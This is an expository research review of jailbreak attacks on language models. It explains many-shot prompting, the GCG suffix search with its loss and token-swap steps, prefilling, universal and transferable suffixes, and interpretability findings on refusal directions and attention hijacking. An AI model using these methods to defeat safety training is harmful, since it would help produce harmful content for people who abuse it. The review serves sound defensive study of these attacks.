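If length itself weakens refusals, harmless text should work as an attack. Kim and colleagues reported that harmless dialogues worked on Llama models, but such dialogues still show an assistant answering every question. A model could copy that pattern, or infer that it is continuing an assistant that never refuses. The researchers similarly suggest that models develop a general tendency to respond.

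Their tests with no dialogue are therefore more informative. They filled the prompt with continuous prose or with meaningless, Latin-like placeholder text. On the Llama 3.1 models, both gave higher success rates than harmful demonstrations did. Prose also worked better than demonstrations on the largest Qwen model, which has 72 billion parameters. With prose, the early peak in success came later than with demonstrations, at around 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

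Repeating a single harmless question and answer until it filled the context was more effective at jailbreaking the Llama models than a varied set of harmful examples. This counts against the idea that the model weighs evidence about the assistant, because the five-hundredth copy of an exchange adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

Every test of harmless filler kept the opening instruction to ignore safety rules, so these results don't show that long text alone defeats safety training. The filler experiments did not include the decisive test, which would compare a harmful request placed after an ordinary instruction and neutral filler with the same request in a short prompt.

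It is also unclear why length would favour the attacker. Kim and colleagues cite earlier findings that models perform worse on long texts and use the middle less well than the beginning and end. But their prompts put the instruction to ignore safety rules at the beginning and the harmful request at the end, where models should handle both relatively well. Perhaps safety training includes few very long prompts, so a model recognises the request but refuses less reliably when the prompt is long. The researchers say they don't know the mechanism, and suggest studying attention and internal activations.

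If the effect holds up without the added instruction, it will matter for defences, because a filter that looks for harmful demonstrations would find none in a prompt full of dummy text. The filter could still catch the request itself.

### Tests that separate the explanations

One experiment on Claude 2.0 varied the subjects of the demonstrations but not their number. Anil and colleagues asked questions about deception after demonstrations drawn only from the discrimination category, and the attack failed. When they drew the demonstrations from every category except deception, the attack worked about as well as it did with demonstrations about deception. Prompts with the same number of demonstrations should be similar in length, so length can't explain the difference.

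The other accounts can explain this result. A narrow set of demonstrations may produce an average that represents a narrow task, or may suggest an assistant that complies only on that subject. Fine-tuning on narrow data might also have effects that don't carry over to other subjects. The experiment is evidence against length as the whole explanation, at least on Claude 2.0, but it doesn't distinguish among the other accounts.

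Kim and colleagues found that demonstrations on mixed subjects had no consistent advantage over demonstrations on a single subject in their open models. They suggest this might be because their demonstrations came from public datasets, while the Anthropic team generated new ones. If demonstrations work best when they contain harmful material that safety training never covered, public datasets would make a weaker attack.

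Changing the order of the demonstrations is another way to test the three accounts. In their simplest forms, all three predict that a counterexample has the same effect wherever it appears in the prompt, because the toy model gives every demonstration the same weight, and order doesn't change the product of factors in simple Bayesian updating or a sum of gradients.

Chen and colleagues inserted one example of a refusal into prompts with 32 harmful demonstrations and measured the attack's success rate on HarmBench requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The rate was 58.0% with the refusal at the start and 42.5% with it in the middle. It fell to 4.2% with the refusal after the harmful request, but then the request is no longer the last question in the prompt. Comparing the start with the middle is therefore fairer, and it suggests that later text has more influence. Any of the three accounts could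 explain this with an added rule that gives recent text more weight. The fine-tuning account already provides a basis for such a rule, because real fine-tuning often processes examples in sequence, and later examples can partly undo the effect of earlier ones.

Pattern copying, Bayesian inference and temporary fine-tuning may also describe the same process at different levels. Induction heads could carry out an approximate Bayesian update, and the result could resemble a small change in the weights. Arora and colleagues studied only the models' outputs and propose looking for the internal mechanism next.

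Researchers could test pattern copying directly by switching off the induction heads while a model reads a many-shot prompt. If refusals returned but the model could still learn harmless tasks from examples, the attack and this learning would depend on different circuits, and a developer might be able to block the attack without losing in-context learning. If the model also lost the ability to learn harmless tasks, that would support the warning that protecting against the attack could damage a useful ability.

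## Optimised suffixes: the objective and the search

To optimise a suffix, the attacker chooses a number that measures how far the model is from agreeing, then keeps changing the suffix to lower it. Unlike a many-shot prompt, the suffix contains no examples of compliance for the model to continue. Zou and five colleagues released the first version of their method, GCG, in July 2023. One of them, Nicholas Carlini, had also led the study that found earlier automatic searches unreliable.

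### An agreeing first line as the target

The suffix goes directly after the request, inside the user's turn. The attacker cannot change the developer's system message before that turn or the marker after it that opens the assistant's turn. The search therefore changes only the tokens of the suffix.

The number that an optimisation tries to lower is its loss. Zou and colleagues use the negative log-likelihood of an affirmative opening, a first line in which the assistant agrees and restates the request. For a harmless request for a poem about rain, the target could be "Sure, here is a poem about rain". In symbols,

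loss = −log p(target | request, suffix)

At a loss of 2.0, the model gives the whole opening a probability of about 14%.

The researchers chose an agreeing first line as the target, rather than a complete harmful answer, for two reasons. Most requests have many answers that would satisfy the attacker, and the one the attacker wrote out may be far less likely than others the model could give. A suffix fitted to one answer would also serve only one request, whereas an agreeing first line follows the same pattern for every request.

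The single word "Sure" is too short a target, because a suffix could make it likely by changing the subject, for example by telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke. A target that restates the request keeps the reply on the subject.

The attack relies on the model to continue after the first line. Zou and colleagues observed that starting with agreement puts a model into a kind of "mode" in which it goes on to produce the objectionable content. This fits how language models work, since a refusal seldom follows a line that promises an answer. It also fits the success of prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of a compliant answer into the assistant's turn. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, count prefilling among the strongest known kinds of jailbreak. A suffix can get the model to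 write such a start itself, even on services that do not let users write in the assistant's turn.

### Why text is hard to optimise

Attacks on image classifiers can use the gradient to adjust every pixel slightly. Text can't be adjusted this way because tokens are discrete, and no token lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". Testing every suffix is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10⁴⁴ suffixes of ten tokens. Even a search that changes one token at a time would need about 300,000 runs of the model at each step to test every possible change.

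This difficulty doesn't arise inside the model, where the first layer replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers, and the later layers respond smoothly to small changes in those numbers. Zou and colleagues found it relatively easy to build attacks from freely adjustable embeddings. But these embeddings usually match no real token, so they can't be entered into public chat services, which accept only text. An earlier method called PEZ tries to solve this problem by repeatedly mapping the adjusted embeddings to real tokens.

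The researchers also suggest why nobody had found a reliable attack of this kind sooner. Earlier work on language systems mostly tried to fool classifiers, such as programs that judge whether a review is favourable. Those attacks can't use gibberish, because the altered text has to keep its meaning or the classifier's changed verdict may be correct. A jailbreak can use gibberish, because no added text should make a model answer a request that it ought to refuse.

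### One step of the search

GCG uses the gradient of the loss to decide which token swaps to test. It represents each token of the suffix as a one-hot vector, with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for the token present is 1, and the others are 0. Real text allows only these two values, but the model's equations also accept values in between, so the gradient can be computed. It gives the rate at which the loss would change if each entry rose slightly.

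From the gradient, the attacker can estimate the effect of a complete swap:

predicted loss = current loss + gradient entry of the new token − gradient entry of the old token

A single backward calculation through the model produces the entries for every token at every position, which give a rough estimate for each of the 300,000 swaps.

In an invented example, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, and the suffix is one token long. The suffix is currently C, which gives a loss of 2.0.

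| Token | Gradient entry | Predicted loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (current) | 0.3 | – | 2.0 |
| A | −0.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| B | −0.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Based on the gradient, A has the lower predicted loss, at 2.0 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 1.1. But when the attacker runs the model with A in the suffix, the loss is 2.1, slightly worse than before. With B, the loss is 1.6, close to the prediction. The search keeps B, which raises the probability of the target opening from about 14% to about 20%. The next step starts from B with a new gradient.

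The prediction for A fails because a gradient describes the slope at the current point, which is a reliable guide only for small changes. Replacing C with A is a large change, and the loss can curve upwards along the way. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to make a shortlist, then chooses from it by running the model on real text.

The older methods differ from GCG in how they choose a swap. HotFlip makes the swap with the best gradient without testing it first, so it would have chosen A in the example. AutoPrompt tests several swaps, but only at one position picked in advance. GCG shortlists tokens at every position, tests a random selection of those swaps and makes the one with the lowest loss. The tests take up most of the computation, and Zou and colleagues allowed AutoPrompt and GCG the same number of them. They were surprised by how much difference the choice of position made.

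GCG changes one token at a time, so it can miss a better suffix that would require two changes at once. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) warn that the search can settle on a mediocre suffix and give uneven results from one request to another. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, since a working suffix may still exist.

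Some of the finished suffixes are partly readable. Zou and colleagues started from arbitrary text, yet part of one suffix was an instruction to repeat the first sentence and begin with agreement, which is close to what the loss rewards. Another suffix contained fragments about grammar and punctuation with no obvious connection to the target.

### One suffix for many requests and models

To find a universal suffix, the attacker adds up the losses for several requests, each with its own target opening, and runs the same search on the total. Suppose two requests each have a loss of 2.0, for a total of 4.0. A swap that changes the losses to 0.5 and 4.0 raises the total to 4.5, even though it greatly reduces the first loss. A swap that changes them to 1.7 and 1.8 lowers the total to 3.5, so the search selects it instead. Over many steps, this favours text that makes the model more likely to agree,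 whatever the request. Zou and colleagues got better results when they added requests one at a time, each only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones.

The same sum can run over several models. If the models share a vocabulary, each gradient entry refers to the same token in all of them, so the attacker can add the gradients directly. The researchers did this with versions of two open chat models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and some of the resulting suffixes also worked on models that weren't used in the search.

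### White-box results in 2023

The main white-box tests used two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, Vicuna-7B, which was trained on answers from ChatGPT, and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. The researchers created a benchmark of harmful requests, AdvBench, which contains two lists. The first consists of harmful strings, 16 tokens long on average, which the model has to reproduce exactly. The second consists of harmful behaviours, written as instructions, and any reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success.

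GCG searched for a new attack text for each string and each individual behaviour. To find the universal suffix, it used 25 behaviours, and the researchers then tested the finished suffix on other behaviours.

| Test | Vicuna: GCG | Vicuna: AutoPrompt | Llama 2: GCG | Llama 2: AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact strings | 88% | 25% | 57% | 3% |
| Single behaviours | 99% | 95% | 56% | 45% |
| Universal suffix, behaviours used in the search | 100% | 96% | 88% | 36% |
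| Universal suffix, held-out behaviours | 98% | 98% | 84% | 35% |

PEZ and GBDA, another earlier method, produced none of the exact strings and never succeeded on more than 11% of behaviours.

The exact strings are the cleanest test of the search. The loss covers the entire string, so a low enough loss means success, and a program can check the result without any judgement about harm. GCG's lead over AutoPrompt is also widest on this test. However, the test is less like a real jailbreak because the optimised tokens made up the whole user message instead of coming after a request.

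AutoPrompt also succeeded on 98% of held-out behaviours on Vicuna, so this test hardly distinguishes it from GCG. Vicuna is an easy target. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent it 50 AdvBench requests with no attack. A language model used as a judge classified 24% of the answers as harmful, and a trained classifier classified 4% as harmful. Neither judge found a harmful answer from Llama 2. The comparison on Llama 2 is therefore more informative. GCG's universal suffix worked on 84% of held-out behaviours on that model, while AutoPrompt's worked on 35%.

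On Llama 2, the universal suffix succeeded far more often than suffixes made for one behaviour at a time (84% against 56%), although a suffix should be easier to optimise for one behaviour than for many. Zou and colleagues don't explain this. Adding up gradients from many requests may cancel some of the errors in each, and the shared suffix may be less closely fitted to the wording of one opening line. The universal search may also have run for longer. The paper describes GCG as succeeding on a "vast majority" of single behaviours, which overstates a 56% success rate.

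### When the model agrees but doesn't answer

The loss covers no tokens after the opening line, so a suffix can reach a very low loss even if the model then refuses, changes the subject or writes nonsense.

Orgad and colleagues showed that an agreeing first line is not enough on its own to produce a harmful answer. They identified the parameters that contributed most to harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks, at most about 0.001% of each model, and set them to zero. When they then prefilled the start of a harmful answer, the altered models went back to refusing. When they also removed the models' ability to refuse, the result was often incoherent text. Ordinary models have those parameters intact, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a suffix produces an agreeing first line but no harmful answer.

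Wan and colleagues collected human labels that give a better idea of how often it happens. In their tests of GCG on Llama 2 and Llama 3, 68 of 1,040 answers contained none of the usual refusal phrases, so a phrase-matching judge would count all 68 as successes. The annotator counted only 41 of them as harmful. Phrase matching also missed seven harmful answers. The phrase list includes ordinary expressions such as "never" and "is not", which can easily appear in an answer that complies.

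A human judge can notice that an answer is off topic or an obvious joke, but still needs a rule for what counts as harm. The annotator, who was one of the researchers, applied different rules to different requests. For weapons or hacking, an answer counted as harmful if the model agreed and gave steps towards the goal, even if the steps would not work. Fake news had to be capable of causing harm, so absurd stories and clearly labelled fiction did not count.

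Under these rules, an attack can count as successful even if the dangerous instructions it produces are wrong. Checking whether they are correct would take expert knowledge. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can program may be able to tell whether code would run, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. The 2023 behaviour results have the same limitation, since Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt as a success, whether or not the answer was correct.

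### Open models since 2023

Later researchers have developed many variants of the search, which Tan and colleagues list, so that it now needs less compute and succeeds more often. Results on newer open models still vary widely, partly because each team used its own search budget and judge.

Nguyen and colleagues ran GCG on three models, with a separate suffix for each of the 50 requests and one answer per suffix. The figures below come from their language-model judge, which followed the scoring instructions from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The judge gives a refusal zero and rates any other answer on how specific and convincing it is. *From Stories to Features* (2026) reports results from a faster version of GCG on all 520 AdvBench behaviours, scored by a StrongREJECT classifier. Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and averaged ten runs.

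| Model | Tested by | Success without attack | Success with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Nguyen and colleagues | 0% | 18% |
| Vicuna 7B | Nguyen and colleagues | 24% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | Nguyen and colleagues | 0% | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B | *From Stories to Features* | 1.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | *From Stories to Features* | 0.6% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Tan and colleagues | – | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Tan and colleagues | – | 39.9% |
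| gpt-oss-20b | Tan and colleagues | about 0% | 4.0% |

The newest models here, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, were both released in 2025, and neither is immune. The two results for Qwen3-8B differ by a factor of two, so neither result is a fixed property of the model. The results for Vicuna and Llama 2 are far below those from 2023. Nguyen and colleagues had adapted the attacks to their available computing power, and their judge counted a response as a success only if it went beyond a reasonable attempt to comply.

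When scored by phrase matching, the same GCG attacks succeeded 34% of the time on Llama 2, 90% on Vicuna and 74% on Qwen3-8B. Tan and colleagues found a similar gap. Phrase matching gave 93.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 68.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, each about 30 points higher than with GPT-4o as the judge. Many of the attacks thus removed the refusal, as the loss rewards, but did not produce a useful harmful answer. Language-model judges can also be wrong, and Nguyen and colleagues had not independently validated theirs.

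Their study also tested an alternative that needs less computation than the search. They sent each unchanged request to Llama 2 a hundred times at a standard randomness setting, and the language-model judge flagged at least one answer as harmful for 50% of the requests. One author read the answers informally and put the figure at about 42%. GCG reached 18% with a single answer per request, after a great deal of computation. A comparison that was fair to GCG would also draw a hundred answers with the suffix in place.

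Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models resist GCG better, perhaps because the loss has a more complicated shape and the search gets stuck more easily. Their results can't establish this, because the three models they tested came from three developers and differ in safety training as well as size. They also used the same small search budget for all three, which may have been enough for a model with half a billion parameters but not for one with 20 billion.

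*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) offers a cleaner comparison because it ran GCG on different sizes of one model family, Pythia. On four tasks, including spotting spam, an attacker generally gained less from extra computing power as the models grew. On two others, matching passwords and comparing word lengths, size made little difference. Most of these tasks have little to do with refusing harmful requests, so the results give only indirect support to the idea that size protects a chat model.

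The low rate on gpt-oss-20b may have another cause. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so agreement in the first line no longer leads straight into the answer, and the model can reconsider. GCG succeeded more often on a set of harmful programming requests than on AdvBench, with rates of 12.3% and 4.0% on gpt-oss-20b and a higher rate on the two smaller models as well. Tan and colleagues suggest that harmful intent is harder for a model to recognise in a programming task.

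GCG can also target the actions of AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes such attacks on Qwen3-4B, in which the optimised text supports a planted instruction. Suffixes made for a single task succeeded 61.3% of the time and universal ones 47.5%, whereas universal suffixes did better on Llama 2. The test included only cases in which the search had already had some success on Qwen3-4B, so these figures probably overstate how often a new search would work.

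## What a suffix changes inside the model

GCG chooses tokens only to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing, so the search doesn't explain why a string of gibberish works. Researchers have compared what happens inside open models when they process a harmful request with and without a suffix. Their explanations involve the activations associated with refusing, how the model divides attention between the request and the suffix, and the first few tokens of the answer.

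### The refusal direction

At each layer, a transformer represents every token by an activation, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations for each group. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

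refusal direction = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

They calculated this difference at every layer and at each template token after the user's message. These are the last tokens a model reads before it answers. They kept one direction per model from these candidates. It had to stop refusals when removed and cause them when added, while changing little else.

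The "refusal direction" is named for its effect on the model's behavior. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, or have no simple meaning.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the average activation is (5, 4) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. These values are invented, and real activations have far more than two numbers. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages, (4, 3), which has a length of 5. Dividing by that length gives (0.8, 0.6), an arrow of length 1 that points the same way.

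We project an activation onto this arrow by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The harmful average gives 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4, and the harmless average gives 1.4. Projecting onto the arrow (−0.6, 0.8), which is at right angles to the first, measures sideways movement.

Now suppose that a harmful request has the activation (6, 2) on its own and (0.2, 1.4) with a suffix.

| | Activation | Along the refusal direction | At right angles to it |
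|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | (6, 2) | 6.0 | −2.0 |
| Request with suffix | (0.2, 1.4) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Change | | −5.0 | +3.0 |

On its own, the harmful request scores 6.0 along the refusal direction, close to the average of 6.4 for harmful requests. Adding the suffix lowers its score to 1.0, close to the average of 1.4 for harmless requests.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) call the drop along the refusal direction the "suffix push" and the sideways movement the "orthogonal shift". In this example, the suffix push is 5 and the orthogonal shift is 3. A real model has many directions at right angles to the refusal direction, and the orthogonal shift combines the movement along all of them into one length.

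### Adding and removing the direction

Arditi and colleagues tested the refusal direction by changing activations while the models ran. To remove the direction, they subtracted each activation's projection onto it, at every layer and every token. In the example, subtracting 6 × (0.8, 0.6) from (6, 2) leaves (1.2, −1.6), whose projection is zero. To add the direction, they added the whole difference between the averages at one layer, which would move a harmless prompt's activation from (1, 1) to (5, 4).

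The tests covered 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Normally the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. With the direction added, they refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

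These results are evidence of causation, because the researchers changed the activations directly without changing the prompts. Removing the direction had little effect on most tests of general ability, which suggests it was not damaging the models overall. But accuracy on TruthfulQA fell consistently, perhaps because its questions about misinformation and stereotypes are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

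The same paper's study of suffixes is much smaller, covering one suffix on one model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. The researchers ran 128 harmful requests without a suffix, with the optimised suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. At the last token before the answer, they measured how closely the model's activation aligned with the refusal direction. The similarity was high for the requests alone and stayed high with random suffixes. With the optimised suffix, it fell to about the level seen for harmless requests.

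The random suffixes show that extra text alone does not cause the drop. But the experiment doesn't establish that the drop makes the model comply, since a suffix changes other activations too. A more direct test would restore the refusal direction with the suffix still in the prompt and check whether the model refuses again.

Ball and colleagues observed the same drop on four models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The most successful suffixes greatly reduced similarity to the refusal direction, while the least successful hardly changed it. This evidence is correlational, but it reduces the likelihood that the result on Qwen 1.8B was peculiar to one suffix. Many-shot prompts may have a related effect, since Chen and colleagues found that harmful demonstrations moved a request's activations towards those of harmless prompts.

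### Attention before the answer begins

Arditi and colleagues also looked at the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B. Without the optimised suffix, these heads put much of their attention weight on the harmful request. Adding the suffix shifted weight from the request to the suffix and reduced the heads' contribution to the refusal direction. Because a head's weights add up to one, any weight the suffix gains must come from other tokens.

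Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested whether this route matters. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 2 2B. They used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 harmful requests.

They then took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked the suffix's influence on the template tokens after the user's message. Nearly all the attacks failed. Blocking its influence on later tokens, such as those in the first line of the response, where the model agrees to the request, only occasionally stopped an attack.

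This is partly expected, because hiding the suffix from the template tokens leaves them with little but the original request. The researchers' reverse test is more informative. They paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same requests, then copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from each successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, even though their prompts still contained the ineffective suffixes. Together, these two causal tests show that a suffix works largely through the few tokens just before the answer.

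To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes at the last of these tokens, Ben-Tov and colleagues use a dominance score:

dominance of a part = (its contribution · total attention output) ÷ (total · total)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the rest of the prompt contributes (1, −1), for a total of (4, 0). The suffix has a dominance of 12/16, or 0.75, and the rest has 0.25.

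In the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, including random characters, formatting instructions and handwritten jailbreaks that demanded cooperation. In successful attacks, the harmful request's contribution almost disappeared. The paper calls this "hijacking".

Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to have higher dominance. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest (0 means no relationship and 1 means the rankings match exactly), which leaves much of the variation unexplained. The pattern also held among attacks that the model refused, so dominance is not just a by-product of a successful attack.

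The researchers found a similar correlation on Qwen2.5 1.5B. When they weakened the strongest attention links between the user's text and the template tokens on three models, the success rate of a set of GCG attacks fell from about 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1 8B. These drops are causal evidence from beyond the main model, though some attacks still succeeded on all three.

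An optimised string may dominate the later layers only when it comes after the request. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) reports that when the string comes before the request, attention in most layers of a Llama model stays on the request even though the jailbreak succeeds.

### Safety training in the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model whose answer starts without a refusal often doesn't refuse later either, because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of its answers. The paper compares the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models, which have had no safety training.

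The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 requests. When its answers were made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. With the same opening, the rate for the base version of Gemma fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually follows such an opening. Safety training can therefore produce good test results by teaching a model little more than the opening. The chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

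Suppose, hypothetically, that the first token of a harmful answer has a probability of 0.5, and the rest of the answer has a probability of 0.2 after that token. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.1. If training lowers only the first token's probability, to 0.001, the probability of the whole answer falls to 0.0002 and the model looks safe. But an attacker who gets the model to produce the first token still gets the rest with a probability of 0.2.

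Qi and colleagues checked whether real models follow this pattern by comparing how the base and chat versions predicted each next token in prewritten harmful answers. The two versions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. This comparison shows what training changed, but does not test how that change affects attacks.

Researchers tested the effect by prefilling, which means supplying the start of the model's answer. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat version of Llama 2 produced harmful output in 42.1% of cases, and given forty tokens, it did so in 57.0%. Most of the increase therefore came from the first five tokens, and even with forty, the model avoided harmful output in more than four cases out of ten.

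The researchers attribute this to the training examples. People who write example answers don't normally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that almost always opens with a refusal gets little practice at recovering from a harmful opening.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. GCG's success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench and from 36.5% to 18.4% on their own set of requests. This is causal evidence that the depth of training matters, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because about half the new safety examples were ordinary refusals from the first token. Nearly a fifth of the attacks still worked, so shallow training can't be the whole explanation.

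Safety training has some effect later in an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe tokens at each position, on three models. Between tokens 20 and 100, a method that trained in stages had 2.7 times as much effect as standard training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

### Whether these are one mechanism

The three accounts could describe successive steps in one process. The suffix dominates attention at the template tokens, so less information about the harmful request reaches them. The activations at those tokens then point less strongly along the refusal direction, which makes the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Because safety training has less effect on later tokens, the model often continues with the harmful answer.

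Refusal depends partly on the template tokens, which fits this sequence. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed the template tokens that normally follow the user's message, without adding any attack. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9% on Llama 3 8B, from 98.0% to 81.3% on Qwen2 7B, and from 100% to 85.3% on Llama 2 7B.

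*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations still carry a signal of harm deep into a harmful answer. The signal was much clearer at an inserted copy of the marker that opens the assistant's turn than at the answer's own tokens. When a model continues a harmful answer, its activations may therefore contain information that it needs to refuse but doesn't use.

However, a suffix also seems to weaken refusal beyond the agreeing first line. Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated their test of blocking the suffix's path to the template tokens, this time with an agreeing opening already in place. If the suffix were needed only to produce that opening, blocking the path should have made no difference, but for most suffixes it still stopped more than 60% of the attacks. Many suffixes also made these prefilled attacks more successful than random suffixes did.

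The link between attention and the refusal direction also needs more evidence. Arditi and colleagues saw both change together, but only with one suffix on a small model. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much the suffix contributed and left its relation to particular directions for later work. They and Ball and colleagues found that rewarding these internal changes during the search can produce more successful suffixes, which suggests that the changes help the suffixes work.

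Some of a model's internal signs that a request is harmful survive an attack. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that attacks suppress some attention heads while others stay active, and that the refusal direction remains strongly active in the middle layers. A successful attack may therefore leave these signs in the model but prevent them from affecting the answer.

### Evidence against a single refusal direction

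Arditi and colleagues permanently removed the refusal direction by editing the models' weights, then tested the edited models on HarmBench. The edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests without a system message but only 22.6% with Meta's default one. For Llama 2 70B, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%. The system message thus restored most refusals in both Llama 2 models even without the direction. The edited Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to more than 70% of requests with or without a system message.

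Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients rather than comparisons of averages to search for other directions that cause refusal when added and prevent it when removed. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which any direction affected refusal.

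The researchers also found directions that worked independently of each other, meaning that an intervention on one left the other unaffected. Directions at right angles don't always meet this requirement, because removing one can change the activation along another in later layers. These causal tests show that the difference between averages finds one effective direction, not necessarily the only one.

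Different kinds of refusal also have different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests beyond a model's abilities and questions with missing information. In Gemma 2 9B, most of the directions had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests in several other categories.

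However, adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B refused both harmless and harmful requests more often, and the choice of direction mostly affected how they phrased the refusal. The directions seem to share a core component. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also finds a direction common to safety refusals and refusals for lack of knowledge, but does not claim to have identified the complete circuit behind it.

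For harmful requests, the distinction between recognising harm and refusing may matter more. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for the two in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They took harmless requests, such as one about turning off the lights in a room, and asked the models whether each could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction made the models answer yes, but they still answered no when the refusal direction was added. This suggests that the refusal direction produces a refusal-like response without changing the judgement of harm.

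They also found that some jailbreaks reduce the refusal signal while leaving much of the harmfulness signal intact. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation in certain layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the same structure in five model families. If a suffix works this way, the model may still represent the request as harmful even though its activation along the refusal direction has dropped.

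A suffix can also weaken several refusal directions at once. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trained Llama 3 8B to use five of them, and GCG suffixes reduced all five by 10% to 15%.

### Newer models

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) added and removed the refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, a model from 2025, with the expected effects on both. The paper also found that an ordinary instruction about the format of the answer can suppress refusal, so suppression doesn't require an optimised string.

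Models that write out their reasoning before they answer are more complicated. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025. They changed the Llama model's activations to turn refusals into compliance. This worked in 39% of cases when the written reasoning was held fixed, 70% when it was removed, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning with its activations changed.

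Whether this model refuses therefore depends partly on the reasoning it writes, though Yang and colleagues changed activations directly and did not test suffixes.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to predict whether reasoning models would refuse. In two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the predicted chance of refusal dropped sharply as the reasoning ended. It dropped little or not at all in the thinking version of Qwen3 and in Microsoft's Phi, which are better at refusing harmful requests.

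Ben-Tov and colleagues' evidence on attention comes from older models, all from 2024 and with at most 8 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't normally test the same mechanism on a closed commercial model, because they don't have access to its activations.

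## How far the attacks carry over to other requests and other models

A GCG search is slow, so attackers save time if they can reuse a finished suffix. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports that in its agent experiments on Qwen3-4B, a search took about an hour and a half on a high-end chip for a single task and about 22 hours for a universal text.

An attacker doesn't need to run a new search for each request if the suffix is universal, or for each model if it is transferable. The attacker can also rerun the search on another model, but not with GCG if that model is closed.

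In many-shot jailbreaking, reusing the method on another model is nearly the same as reusing the text, because attackers don't tailor the demonstrations to a particular model. They can send the same prompt to any model with a long enough context window, changing at most the labels that mark the turns.

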